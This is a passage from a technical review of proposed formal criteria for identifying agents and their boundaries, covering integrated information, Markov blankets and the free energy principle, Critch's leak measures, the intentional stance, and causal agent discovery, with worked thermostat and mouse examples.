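A thermostat seems to score poorly on either version. If someone cut off its readings, the switch would last as long as before, but the room's temperature would vary more. The room depends on the link to stay in a small range of states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the similar case of a person whose survival depends on what an artificial pancreas measures. If persistence is the only standard, a tool that serves someone else's purpose hardly counts as an agent.

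The results also depend on the researcher's choice of timescale, measure of viability, alternative surroundings and the boundary itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert find that hurricanes, like rocks, gain little from their link to their surroundings, because the test moves each hurricane only to another patch of warm ocean and cool air. If the test also moved hurricanes to deserts, their link to warm water would matter a great deal. Negative entropy is also an imperfect measure of viability, because a person who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy.

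Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the most semantic information. A system found this way would be an agent to the extent that its semantic information is high. They leave the search, and the choice of which version of the measure to maximise, to future work.

### A boundary that opens and closes

Integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness, identifies sets of parts that work as a unit. It calculates how a set's present state constrains the set's past and future, then removes the influence of one part of the set on the rest, choosing the cut that changes those constraints least. The size of that change is Φ, the set's integrated information, which is zero if some cut changes nothing. Where candidate sets overlap, the theory selects the one with the largest Φ.

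Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, try this on a system made up of a sensor, a motor and an environment, each a single unit that is either +1 or −1. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor and the motor affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly, and the researchers vary the strength of this connection while keeping the other three at 1.

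Only two sets have a Φ above zero: the sensor with the motor, and all three units together. The whole loop has the larger Φ when the extra connection is weak, and the sensor-motor pair does when it is strong. But a strong connection makes the motor influence the sensor so heavily that the environment has almost no effect on the pair. At a strength of about 1.1, which set has the larger Φ depends on the present state, so the boundary shifts between the pair and the whole loop from one moment to the next.

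Aguilera and colleagues think that this shifting is what agency looks like, because an agent opens and closes its coupling with the world. If ΔΦ is the pair's Φ minus the whole loop's, their score is the average absolute value of ΔΦ minus the absolute value of its average. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1. If the same set always has the higher Φ, the score is zero.

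Aguilera and colleagues then evolved controllers for a simple task. The agent could move between two squares, one of them lit, and had to stay in the light, which switched squares with a probability of 1/32 at each step. Most of the 20 best controllers scored above zero when the strength of coupling between agent and environment was near 1, but most scored zero at most other strengths. They speculate that the task was possible near 1 but not easy, so the agent had to filter out noise to succeed.

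This is only modest support for the idea, because an agent could usually do the task without the supposed mark of agency, and one can't tell from a score of zero whether the boundary stayed around the agent or around the whole loop. But the experiment does show that a boundary drawn by causal integration can move even when the list of parts stays the same.

### Agents that move

Every measure so far treats a candidate agent as a fixed set of variables. Biehl argues that this is too restrictive, because agents move and exchange matter with their surroundings. A glider in the Game of Life starts inside a 3×3 block of cells but has left it completely after 12 steps, so a boundary fixed around that block would then enclose only empty grid. Which cells belong to the glider also depends on the grid's starting pattern, and many starting patterns produce no glider.

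One could find the glider separately at each step and then match up the results. But if two gliders collide and a glider emerges, this method doesn't determine which of the two it is, if either. Biehl notes that one Markov-blanket account of organisms has the same problem.

Biehl's candidates are therefore patterns in space and time. A pattern specifies the values of certain variables at certain moments, and these can be different variables at each moment. It counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, one divides the pattern into parts and calculates

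log₂ (probability of the whole pattern ÷ product of the probabilities of its parts).

The pattern's *complete local integration* is the lowest value that any division gives, and an entity needs a value above zero.

One example is a system of two independent bits that never change, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts, so its integration is log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit. The pattern "the first bit is 1 and the second bit is 1" has probability 1/4, the same as the product of its parts' probabilities, so its integration is 0. The measure correctly links one bit across time and does not link two unrelated bits, which is where A* failed with the coins.

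Biehl then defines perceptions and actions for any collection of such patterns, with the perception-action loop as a special case. Not every entity is an agent, since soap bubbles count as entities but not as agents.

### Identical copies

Even a pattern that moves may have an exact double. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) points out that two identical objects can't be told apart by their contents. But altering one of them can change its future without changing the other's.

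Doubrovinski measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces one string from another. A *lineage* is a series of regions, one at each time step, in which a short program can turn the contents of each region into those of the next, and back again. A lineage doesn't always follow an object. If a short program can describe the whole starting pattern, as it can for a single glider, then a short program can also describe every region, and a lineage can leave the object for empty space. Leaving a random block of 100 bits would take a lineage about 20 steps, with a limit of 5 bits of change per step.

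A second condition therefore requires interventions, which replace the contents of a region with each possible alternative in turn. A later region is a descendant only if its contents identify the replacement in at least three-quarters of cases. A short program must also be able to locate the descendant, which prevents someone from assembling it out of scattered cells.

Doubrovinski tests the definition on the parity rule, under which each cell's next value is the XOR of its neighbours' values. A square of side q becomes four separate individuals by time q. The range of program-length limits that give this result grows roughly as q², so the choice of limit matters less for larger squares.

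Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can go through identical states and still contain different individuals. This is plausible because remembering and copying produced the same data in the last row of the one-bit table. Watching a system, for however long, may therefore not be enough to find its individuals, in which case the visitors to the exoplanet would have to interfere with it.

### The size of the search

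Finding agents automatically also means comparing a huge number of candidates. Aguilera and colleagues' three units have only seven non-empty subsets, but a 10×10 patch of the Game of Life has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, even at a single time step.

Biehl's patterns make the search larger still, because the values can extend over many time steps and each pattern needs its own test. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten values into parts, and about 52 trillion to divide twenty. Biehl accepts that the calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations. Doubrovinski's measure depends on the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can find in every case.

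Researchers can narrow the search by considering only compact regions or a few likely boundaries. This is sensible in practice, but it relies on some of the prior knowledge that the programme was meant to avoid.

### Information without goals

Most of these measures do not include a goal. Suppose an engineer wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats a room that is already warm. In the one-bit model, the rule changes from S′ = E to S′ = NOT E. The values of A*, A, nC and NTIC stay the same, because mutual information does not depend on which value of one variable is paired with which value of the other. The thermostat's empowerment is also unchanged, since the room would respond to the heater as before.

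Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can detect some reversals of this kind. When they changed their simulated agent so that it moved away from food, the value of its information became negative. But the measure does so by assuming that every system's goal is to keep existing. They defend this assumption by noting that survival is almost always necessary for other goals. Being necessary for other goals doesn't make survival the goal of a thermostat, or of a bee that dies defending its hive.

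Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object to several other information measures on related grounds. These measures describe statistical relations between variables as seen by an observer who treats the system as if it had an organisation of its own. Horibe and Suzuki think an agent must regulate itself towards goals it generates, a view close to accounts of life as self-maintaining organisation.

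Biehl's thesis also leaves goals undefined, but it gives a reason to look for entities before goals. A single action rarely reveals a goal, so an observer has to follow a sequence of perceptions and actions and must know that they all belong to the same entity.

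## Do Markov blankets mark out agents?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later proposed that such a blanket separates every lasting thing, from a cell to a person, from its surroundings. If he is right, researchers could find an agent's boundary by looking for this statistical pattern.

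### The blanket of one variable

Pearl worked with graphs in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give his rule that a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its children's other parents.

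Suppose the weather affects a room's air temperature, which affects a sensor's reading, which affects a switch. The heater runs if the switch is closed and the mains supply is working, and running it adds to the electricity bill. The switch's Markov blanket consists of its parent (the reading), its child (the heater) and the heater's other parent (the mains supply). Anyone who knows these three learns nothing more about the switch from the weather, the air temperature or the bill.

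The mains supply belongs in the blanket even though it has no effect on the switch. Suppose a worn switch closes only half the time when the reading is low, and the mains works nine times in ten. Now suppose the reading is low and the heater is off. Either the switch is open (probability 0.5) or it is closed and the mains has failed (0.5 × 0.1), so the probability that it is closed is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Learning that the mains has failed raises this probability to 1/2.

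Every variable in such a graph has a blanket, whether or not it has anything to do with an agent. If each cell of the Game of Life gets one node per time step, a cell has nine parents, nine children and 24 other cells that share a child with it, so its blanket has 42 nodes. This is true of both a cell in a glider and a cell in empty space. Beck and Ramstead accept that the definition is too broad to pick out objects by itself.

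### From a blanket to inference

Friston's *free energy principle* sorts a system's states into four kinds. In a thermostat, the external states might be the air and walls of the room, the sensory state the sensor's reading, the active state the current to the heater, and the internal states whatever the thermostat has stored. The blanket consists of the sensory and active states. Each kind of state may change only in response to certain others:

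| State | What can directly affect it |
|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states |

This *influence condition* rules out any direct effect between inside and outside. The principle also needs an *independence condition*:

p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket).

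These are the probabilities of finding the system in each state at a random moment, once its statistics have settled down.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, then argue from the blanket to inference. Each blanket state comes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states. Pairing the two lets the average internal state stand for a distribution, as if it were a belief about the outside world. The *free energy* of that belief is

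F = −log p(blanket) + D(belief ‖ p(external | blanket)).

The first term, the surprisal, is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. D measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution, and is zero only if they match. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a sensor that is wrong one time in ten reads "cold". Leaving the heater aside, the surprisal is 1 bit, and the correct probability that the room is cold is 0.9. An internal state that represents this probability as 0.9 has a free energy of 1 bit, and one that represents it as 0.5 has a free energy of about 1.74 bits.

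According to Friston and colleagues, internal and active states change, on average, in the direction that lowers F. The internal states therefore look as if they are improving a belief, and the active states as if they are keeping the blanket in its usual condition. But the argument is meant to cover anything that has a blanket and lasts, so even if it succeeds, it does not distinguish agents from other things of this kind.

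### The primordial soup

Friston illustrated the idea in *Life as We Know It* (2013) with a simulated "primordial soup". Its particles moved, each with its own chaotic chemistry, and affected one another only at short range. Once the soup had settled, Friston recorded which particles were close enough to interact and picked out a small, densely connected cluster as the internal states. He applied Pearl's rule to this network and identified the particles around the cluster as its blanket. He then divided the blanket into active particles, which the external ones did not affect, and sensory particles. The result looked like a cell with a membrane.

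Friston and colleagues describe a later simulation in which the chemistry of the internal molecules also predicted how some external molecules moved. The two sides were therefore correlated, which is unsurprising because influences pass between them through the blanket.

The procedure used the pattern of influences without checking for independence. Friston and colleagues warn in a footnote that the usual rule about parents and children does not apply directly to influences of this kind. Pearl's graphs have no loops, but neighbours in the soup continually affect each other.

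### Influence without independence

The two sides of a Markov blanket can have no direct effect on each other and still be statistically dependent given the blanket's present state. For example, if a thermostat stores its average reading over the past hour, that average and the temperature of the walls don't directly affect each other, but both reflect how warm the air has been. Someone who knows the present reading and whether the heater is on can still learn something about the walls from the stored average, because the blanket's present state doesn't include the history that links the two sides.

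Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove the point in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* with a system of four fluctuating quantities. Each row of the table shows how the four quantities affect one quantity's rate of change, to which the model adds random noise.

| Rate of change of | External | Sensory | Active | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
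| Sensory | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Active | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Internal | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

The zeros are exactly where the influence condition requires them, but the external and internal quantities still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active ones, so the independence condition fails. Biehl and colleagues also construct the opposite case, where inside and outside affect each other directly with a strength of about 0.08, but the effects cancel and the independence condition holds exactly. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had argued that the influence condition implies the independence condition.

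Friston and colleagues agree that neither condition implies the other, but say the principle applies only to systems that meet both. They look for such systems among those with *sparse coupling*, where no state responds to all the others. Their analysis splits a system's average movement into a part that carries it towards more probable states and a *solenoidal* part that carries it round among equally probable ones, much as water in a draining sink both falls and swirls. Both conditions can hold if no solenoidal flow links the active or internal states with the external or sensory ones.

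The step to inference also has problems. In Friston's 2013 version, the belief depends only on the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues give examples that meet both conditions but have no belief of the required kind, and others that have one but where D can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues answer that a large D doesn't matter if it is constant, since adding a constant to F doesn't change its gradient. They concede that nothing guarantees a constant D, and say that the inference appears only on average.

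Because the blanket state determines the average internal state, it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states, as Biehl and colleagues point out. It could equally be attributed to a perfect record of the thermostat's reading and heater current.

### How common are blankets?

A few counterexamples might be freaks. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, therefore analyse a whole class of systems, linear ones with random noise and weak coupling. They assume the influence condition and work out algebraically when independence follows. With one quantity of each kind, their result implies that the correlation left between inside and outside, once the blanket is known, is roughly

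¼ × (sensory→external × sensory→internal + active→external × active→internal),

where each arrow stands for the strength of one effect. If all four strengths are 0.1, the leftover correlation is only 0.005, so very weakly coupled systems do have approximate blankets. An exact blanket requires the terms to cancel or vanish. They vanish in a one-way loop, where the sensory state affects only the inside and the active state affects only the outside, but stronger coupling generally spoils this case too.

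The limits on solenoidal flow are harder to meet. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that the argument for inference seems to rule out such flow between any two of the four kinds of state, a much stronger condition than a blanket requires. Aguilera and colleagues find that a weakly coupled system can meet this condition only if active states stop affecting external ones directly and sensory states stop affecting internal ones, in which case the names "active" and "sensory" no longer fit well. Real organisms also depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, which the required symmetry rules out.

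Aguilera and colleagues also raise an objection that applies even where a blanket exists. The principle describes the average movement of all the trajectories that share a blanket state, but a single system's movement also depends on its history. In one of their examples, a system spirals towards zero while the average movement points away from zero.

Defenders have replied in two ways. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) argues that a missing solenoidal coupling was never a strict test of whether something is a system, and that the critics' reading of the principle is not entirely faithful. The other reply relaxes the definition of a blanket. *The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja and colleagues, 2021) had argued that the principle can't cover everything, because some interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the logic but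 denies that such systems are common. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. A *blanket index* measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and it is zero for a strict blanket. The probability of finding a soft blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

This may preserve the principle's generality, but it weakens the case for using blankets to find agents, because a soft blanket is little evidence of an agent if nearly every large system contains one.

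### A test on dividing spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) looked for blankets in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse. The simulation produces spots that compete for one of the chemicals, grow, divide and die. These spots seem like good candidates for simple organisms with blankets.

Pearson compared the concentration in a spot's core with the concentration in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations of spots. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the spot's edge. If the flux were a Markov blanket, conditioning on it would have removed the mutual information between core and ring, but it raised the mutual information by 73%. Pearson attributes this to the fact that flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. If the flux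 is fixed, a higher concentration inside has to go with a higher one outside, just as knowing that the heater is off makes the state of the switch informative about the mains. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge instead removed only 19% of the mutual information.

A thicker blanket, made up of the flux and a band of the surrounding chemicals, worked. Pearson conditioned on this blanket and measured how much information the core still shared with a ring beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson ran the same test on empty discs the size of a spot, about 21 pixels in radius.

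| Width of band (pixels) | Spots (bits) | Empty discs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

(Values below zero are noise in the estimates.) The band separates inside from outside because diffusion is local, and it does the same for patches that contain no spot. Spots differ only in needing a wider band.

Pearson also computed a variational free energy for each spot. It rose before a division and fell afterwards, as one might hope for a lifelike system. A crude measure of how far the spot's shape differed from the average followed the same pattern, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.93. The simulation's equations contain no beliefs, so this pattern in the free energy is poor evidence of inference.

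The test covered one chemical system at one setting and used summaries of each side at a single moment. It still gives a clearer result than the algebra alone, because someone using blankets to identify organisms would expect the spots to stand out more than they did.

### A feature of the model or of the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues raise the more philosophical objection that the free energy literature conflates two kinds of Markov blanket, and so mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the system being modelled. Pearl's blanket is a tool for reasoning with a model, which researchers use to identify the variables they can ignore. Friston's is supposed to be a real boundary through which a system senses and acts.

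If a modeller leaves the mains supply out of the graph, the switch's blanket shrinks to the reading and the heater, even though the wiring is unchanged. A modeller who treats a blanket as a physical boundary therefore needs further reasons to think that the model has the right variables and arrows.

Beck and Ramstead concede much of the disputed point in their answer. They say that labelling something an object need not have any metaphysical significance, and that good labels are useful because they help us predict and compress what we observe. For example, calling a cluster of particles a proton lets a physicist predict its charge and mass without following its parts. This is a sensible defence of blankets as a modelling tool, but it doesn't establish that they are boundaries that exist whether or not anyone models them.

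### One boundary or many?

Philosophers who accept Markov blankets still disagree about which one bounds the mind. Jakob Hohwy places the boundary where receptors deliver their signals to the nervous system and where commands for movement leave it, mainly in the spinal cord. In his view, the mind has to infer everything beyond that boundary, including the rest of the body.

Hohwy therefore rejects the "extended mind", the view that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. The owner's brain represents the notebook as an outside object. If the notebook were also inside the mind, Hohwy argues, there would be two overlapping agents with different boundaries. Hohwy also thinks the system that minimises prediction error over the long run is most likely the biological organism.

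Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that organisms have many nested blankets, and that these change. Each cell has one, and so does each microbe in the gut. While someone wears spectacles, they are part of the system that gathers evidence, but if the wearer loses them, they become an outside object. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly changes its body, food and way of moving, but doesn't die. For Clark, the lasting agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, and the blanket that matters depends on what we want to explain.

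The definition supports Clark's claim that there are many blankets. Hohwy's appeal to long-run prediction error could still favour one of them, but that criterion isn't part of the blanket itself, and the caterpillar example shows that even a biological organism need not keep the same boundary. Clark's position also has a problem, because if our interests decide which blanket counts, we can't use blankets alone to find an agent.

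Clark also doubts that "modelling the world" means much when every surviving organism does it. A bacterium may follow chemical gradients through simple reactions, without predicting anything. If so, it mirrors its environment only as the shape of a boat mirrors the ocean.

### Blankets that move

In 2013, Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leave the flame almost at once. Beck and Ramstead think this wrongly treats a blanket as a fixed set of parts. Their method lets each part change its role over time.

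Beck and Ramstead also define independence over whole histories, so inside and outside only have to be independent given the blanket's entire history. The thermostat with the stored average passes this test because the history of its readings determines the average, and the walls give no further information about it. This definition avoids many of the earlier counterexamples, since a history-based blanket exists whenever the influence condition holds and the noise on each side is independent. It also admits even more blankets, and Beck and Ramstead choose among them by looking for the simplest description of the whole system.

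The method works roughly as follows:

- It summarises the environment, the boundary and the interior of each object with a few hidden variables. Interior and environment variables can't affect each other directly.
- It gives every observed part a label at each moment: environment, boundary or interior. A part can't go straight from interior to environment.
- It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, then adjusts the rules that govern both, with a built-in preference for simple models.
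- It repeats this at least ten times and keeps the run that explains the data best.

Beck and Ramstead tested their method for detecting Markov blankets on four simulations. One was of Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that passes a swing from one end to the other.

| Simulation | What the method labelled as an object |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | The moving balls, on whichever side they were |
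| Burning fuse | The flame, with a boundary at its front and back |
| Lorenz attractor (a point that circles two centres chaotically) | The point while it circled one centre |
| Particles that form a cell-like cluster | Five objects, including a membrane and a nucleus at different stages |

An older method with fixed blankets always picked the middle ball of the cradle, however the balls moved. The new results are closer to what people see, and the flame example is a good response to the objection that blankets can't move. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object. The method also can't yet make reliable predictions, because it assumes linear dynamics and lets the labels change independently of the hidden variables.

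None of the four systems contains an obvious agent. The Lorenz example has only one moving point, so "object" and "environment" refer to two phases of its motion. The cell's membrane counted as a new object when it grew moving arms, though a biologist would probably say that the same membrane had changed. Another common solution for the cradle labelled a ball as environment on one side and as object on the other. The mathematics treats inside and outside alike, so finding a division doesn't show which side, if either, is the agent.

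### Measuring the leaks

Andrew Critch, in the third part of a series of posts called *Boundaries* (2022), starts from the fact that living things have boundaries that leak. Critch divides the world into the viscera V (the inside), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. The passive boundary carries influence inwards and the active boundary carries it outwards. A prime marks the next time step. Two quantities measure the leaks:

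- Infiltration, I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P), is what the environment adds to a prediction of the agent's side when the inside and both boundaries are already known.
- Exfiltration, I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E), is what the inside adds to a prediction of the outside when the environment and both boundaries are already known.

If both are zero, everything that crosses goes through the proper channel. The thermostat with the stored average has no leaks by this standard, even though its average and its walls are correlated. This is because Critch asks what adds information about the next step, not whether the two sides are independent now.

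Suppose the thermostat also stores a bit that is 1 half the time. The bit keeps its value unless the mains voltage dips, which happens in 1% of steps and resets the bit to 0. When the bit is 1, knowing whether the voltage dipped removes 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its next value. When the bit is 0, the dip makes no difference, so infiltration averages about 0.04 bits per step. If the electronics also hum whenever the bit is 1, and an outside observer could not otherwise predict its value, a full bit leaks out. The blanket index gives one number for how imperfect a blanket is, whereas Critch's measures would show that this boundary is much better at blocking outside influences than at containing information.

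A low score doesn't make something an agent. A stone leaks little, and a modeller can lower infiltration by counting more of the surroundings as passive boundary, just as enlarging the input in the Game of Life made every influence count as input. Averages in bits can also hide the leaks that matter most. If an anvil has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the thermostat at each step, it adds only about 0.00002 bits of infiltration, while the voltage dips add nearly 2,000 times as much.

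## Is the boundary discovered or chosen?

Hohwy and Clark disagree about which Markov blanket bounds a mind, and also about whether that boundary is discovered or chosen. Hohwy thinks the right boundary is a fact about the organism that an observer can get wrong, while Clark thinks it depends on what the observer wants to explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a view between these two. He thinks calling something an agent is a way of describing it, but that the description works far better for some systems than for others.

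### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the system's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use what its parts are for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever they make reasonable. As Biehl and Virgo (2022) explain in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Dennett advises calling a system an agent if the intentional stance gives us better predictions than the physical stance.

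*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. A mechanical description of the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. This is true even if the network only reacts to the board without searching ahead.

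The advantage of the intentional stance also depends on the observer. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict the Go program's moves from the list of numbers and would gain nothing by attributing goals to it.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for each and applies Bayes' rule:

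P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

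Their formulas are simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose the triangle is moving right along an L-shaped corridor. It moves right three more times, meets a wall, and moves up three times towards a red balloon at the far end. The other three balloons are behind it.

- **Device.** The observer has to learn a separate habit for each situation. The probability of a move is (times the triangle has already made it in this situation + 1) ÷ (times it has been in this situation + 4). The moves to the right get 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6. The turn at the wall gets 1/4, and the last two moves, with open floor ahead, get 1/4 and 2/5. The product is 1/800.
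- **Agent.** The probability that the red balloon is the goal is 1/4. The probability that the next move is the best one is (best moves so far + 1) ÷ (moves so far + 2), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Multiplying all of these gives 1/28. The other balloons add almost nothing, because every move leads away from them.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/28) / (1/28 + 1/800), or about 0.97. It is this high because a single goal predicts the triangle's moves in all three situations, while treating it as a device requires a new habit for each.

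The table gives results for some of the paths Orseau and colleagues tried. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
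| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. On the path with a change of target, the result depends heavily on the list of hypotheses. If agents may switch goals, their score is 30.30, and an agent is about 700 trillion times as likely as a device. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, their score rises to 92.14, and a device is about a trillion times as likely as an agent.

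The comparison also isn't quite even, because the agent hypothesis uses the triangle's position on the map, while the device hypothesis uses only the cell ahead and the last move. Some of the agent hypothesis's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from having a goal.

Orseau and colleagues consider a more general version in which a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities. The agent hypothesis can then be favoured only by a limited margin, because a device program can include an interpreter that works out the best actions for any goal. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but almost everything might then look like an agent, because planning time isn't penalised under the agent hypothesis. They suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting a goal's length twice. The system's behaviour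 doesn't determine how large that penalty should be.

### Physical states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, test for consistency instead of prediction. They suppose an observer already knows how a machine works, and ask whether the machine's internal states could represent beliefs. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. The interpretation also includes a model of how that world changes and produces the machine's inputs.

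An interpretation is consistent if each input takes the machine to a state that represents the old belief updated by Bayes' rule. This is the same kind of update that an agent in a POMDP applies to its belief state. If the old belief gave the input a probability of zero, the new state can represent any belief.

One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3 of the time, and they start out equally likely. Three more heads than tails then means odds of 2³ to 1, or a probability of 8/9, for the first coin. But we can interpret the same machine equally well using coins that land heads 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, and the same difference then means a probability of 27/28.

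Nothing inside the machine makes one interpretation better than the other. Virgo and colleagues accept that there is "an element of choice", though they leave open whether a designer's intentions or natural selection could single out one interpretation.

The machine's workings still rule out many interpretations. For a given state and input, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, so every possible next state must represent that belief. If every input can take a finite machine from any state to any state, all its states must represent the same belief, even if some of the changes are rare. For example, if noise could set a thermostat's one stored bit to either value, even once in a billion steps, its beliefs about the room could not vary with that bit. This requirement is too strict for real hardware, which always has some noise. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for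 approximate reasoning, but do not work them out.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) links these interpretations to a principle from control theory about when a controller must contain a model of its surroundings. The link is unexpected because "model" means something quite different in control theory than in Bayesian statistics.

Biehl and Virgo add goals. They consider machines whose output depends only on their internal state, and say that such a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions:

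- Its states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the POMDP's hidden state.
- Its output is always the best action for the belief that its state represents.

They prove that such machines exist by building one from a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of two hidden states. Each input changes the number according to Bayes' rule, and the machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

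On this definition, an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it solves. The definition does not refer to the machine's actual surroundings. The machine's beliefs can be false, and it never observes the rewards, which may exist only in the interpretation.

This makes agents easy to find. A simple thermostat fits a POMDP that rewards heating a cold room, and one with its wires reversed fits a POMDP that rewards heating a warm room. Even a stone, treated as a machine that always gives the same output, solves a POMDP with one hidden state in which that output earns the most reward. To exclude the stone, we would need a further rule about which POMDPs count.

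### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the test in *Agents and Devices* could mistake this rock for an agent, since that test looks only at what a system actually does. They also point out that a single yes-or-no choice is already too short to compress.

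Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse chooses left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and either gets some cheese or doesn't (U). The graph is

D → X → U.

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

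Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. To change a mechanism, an experimenter could alter the ice or the cheese in every trial and wait for the mouse to learn. An experimenter who changed the mouse's position in only one trial, after it had learned, would be intervening on X itself.

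If the experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left. It also learns to go left if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. The mechanisms for the cheese and the ice therefore both have an arrow to the mechanism of D. There is no such arrow from the width of the pipe to the rock.

The full procedure has three steps:

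1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. Call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it survives when W stops affecting anything else, but disappears when V stops affecting anything else.
3. Label V a decision and W a utility (something an agent values for its own sake) whenever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

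The mouse would stop caring about the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The arrow from the ice is therefore not terminal, and the mouse values its position only as a means. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes the first half of the test because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph. It passes the second half because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice didn't affect where it went. The procedure correctly labels D a decision and U a utility.

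Kenton and colleagues prove that it always finds the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Every agent can affect something it values, and connected decisions and utilities all belong to one agent.
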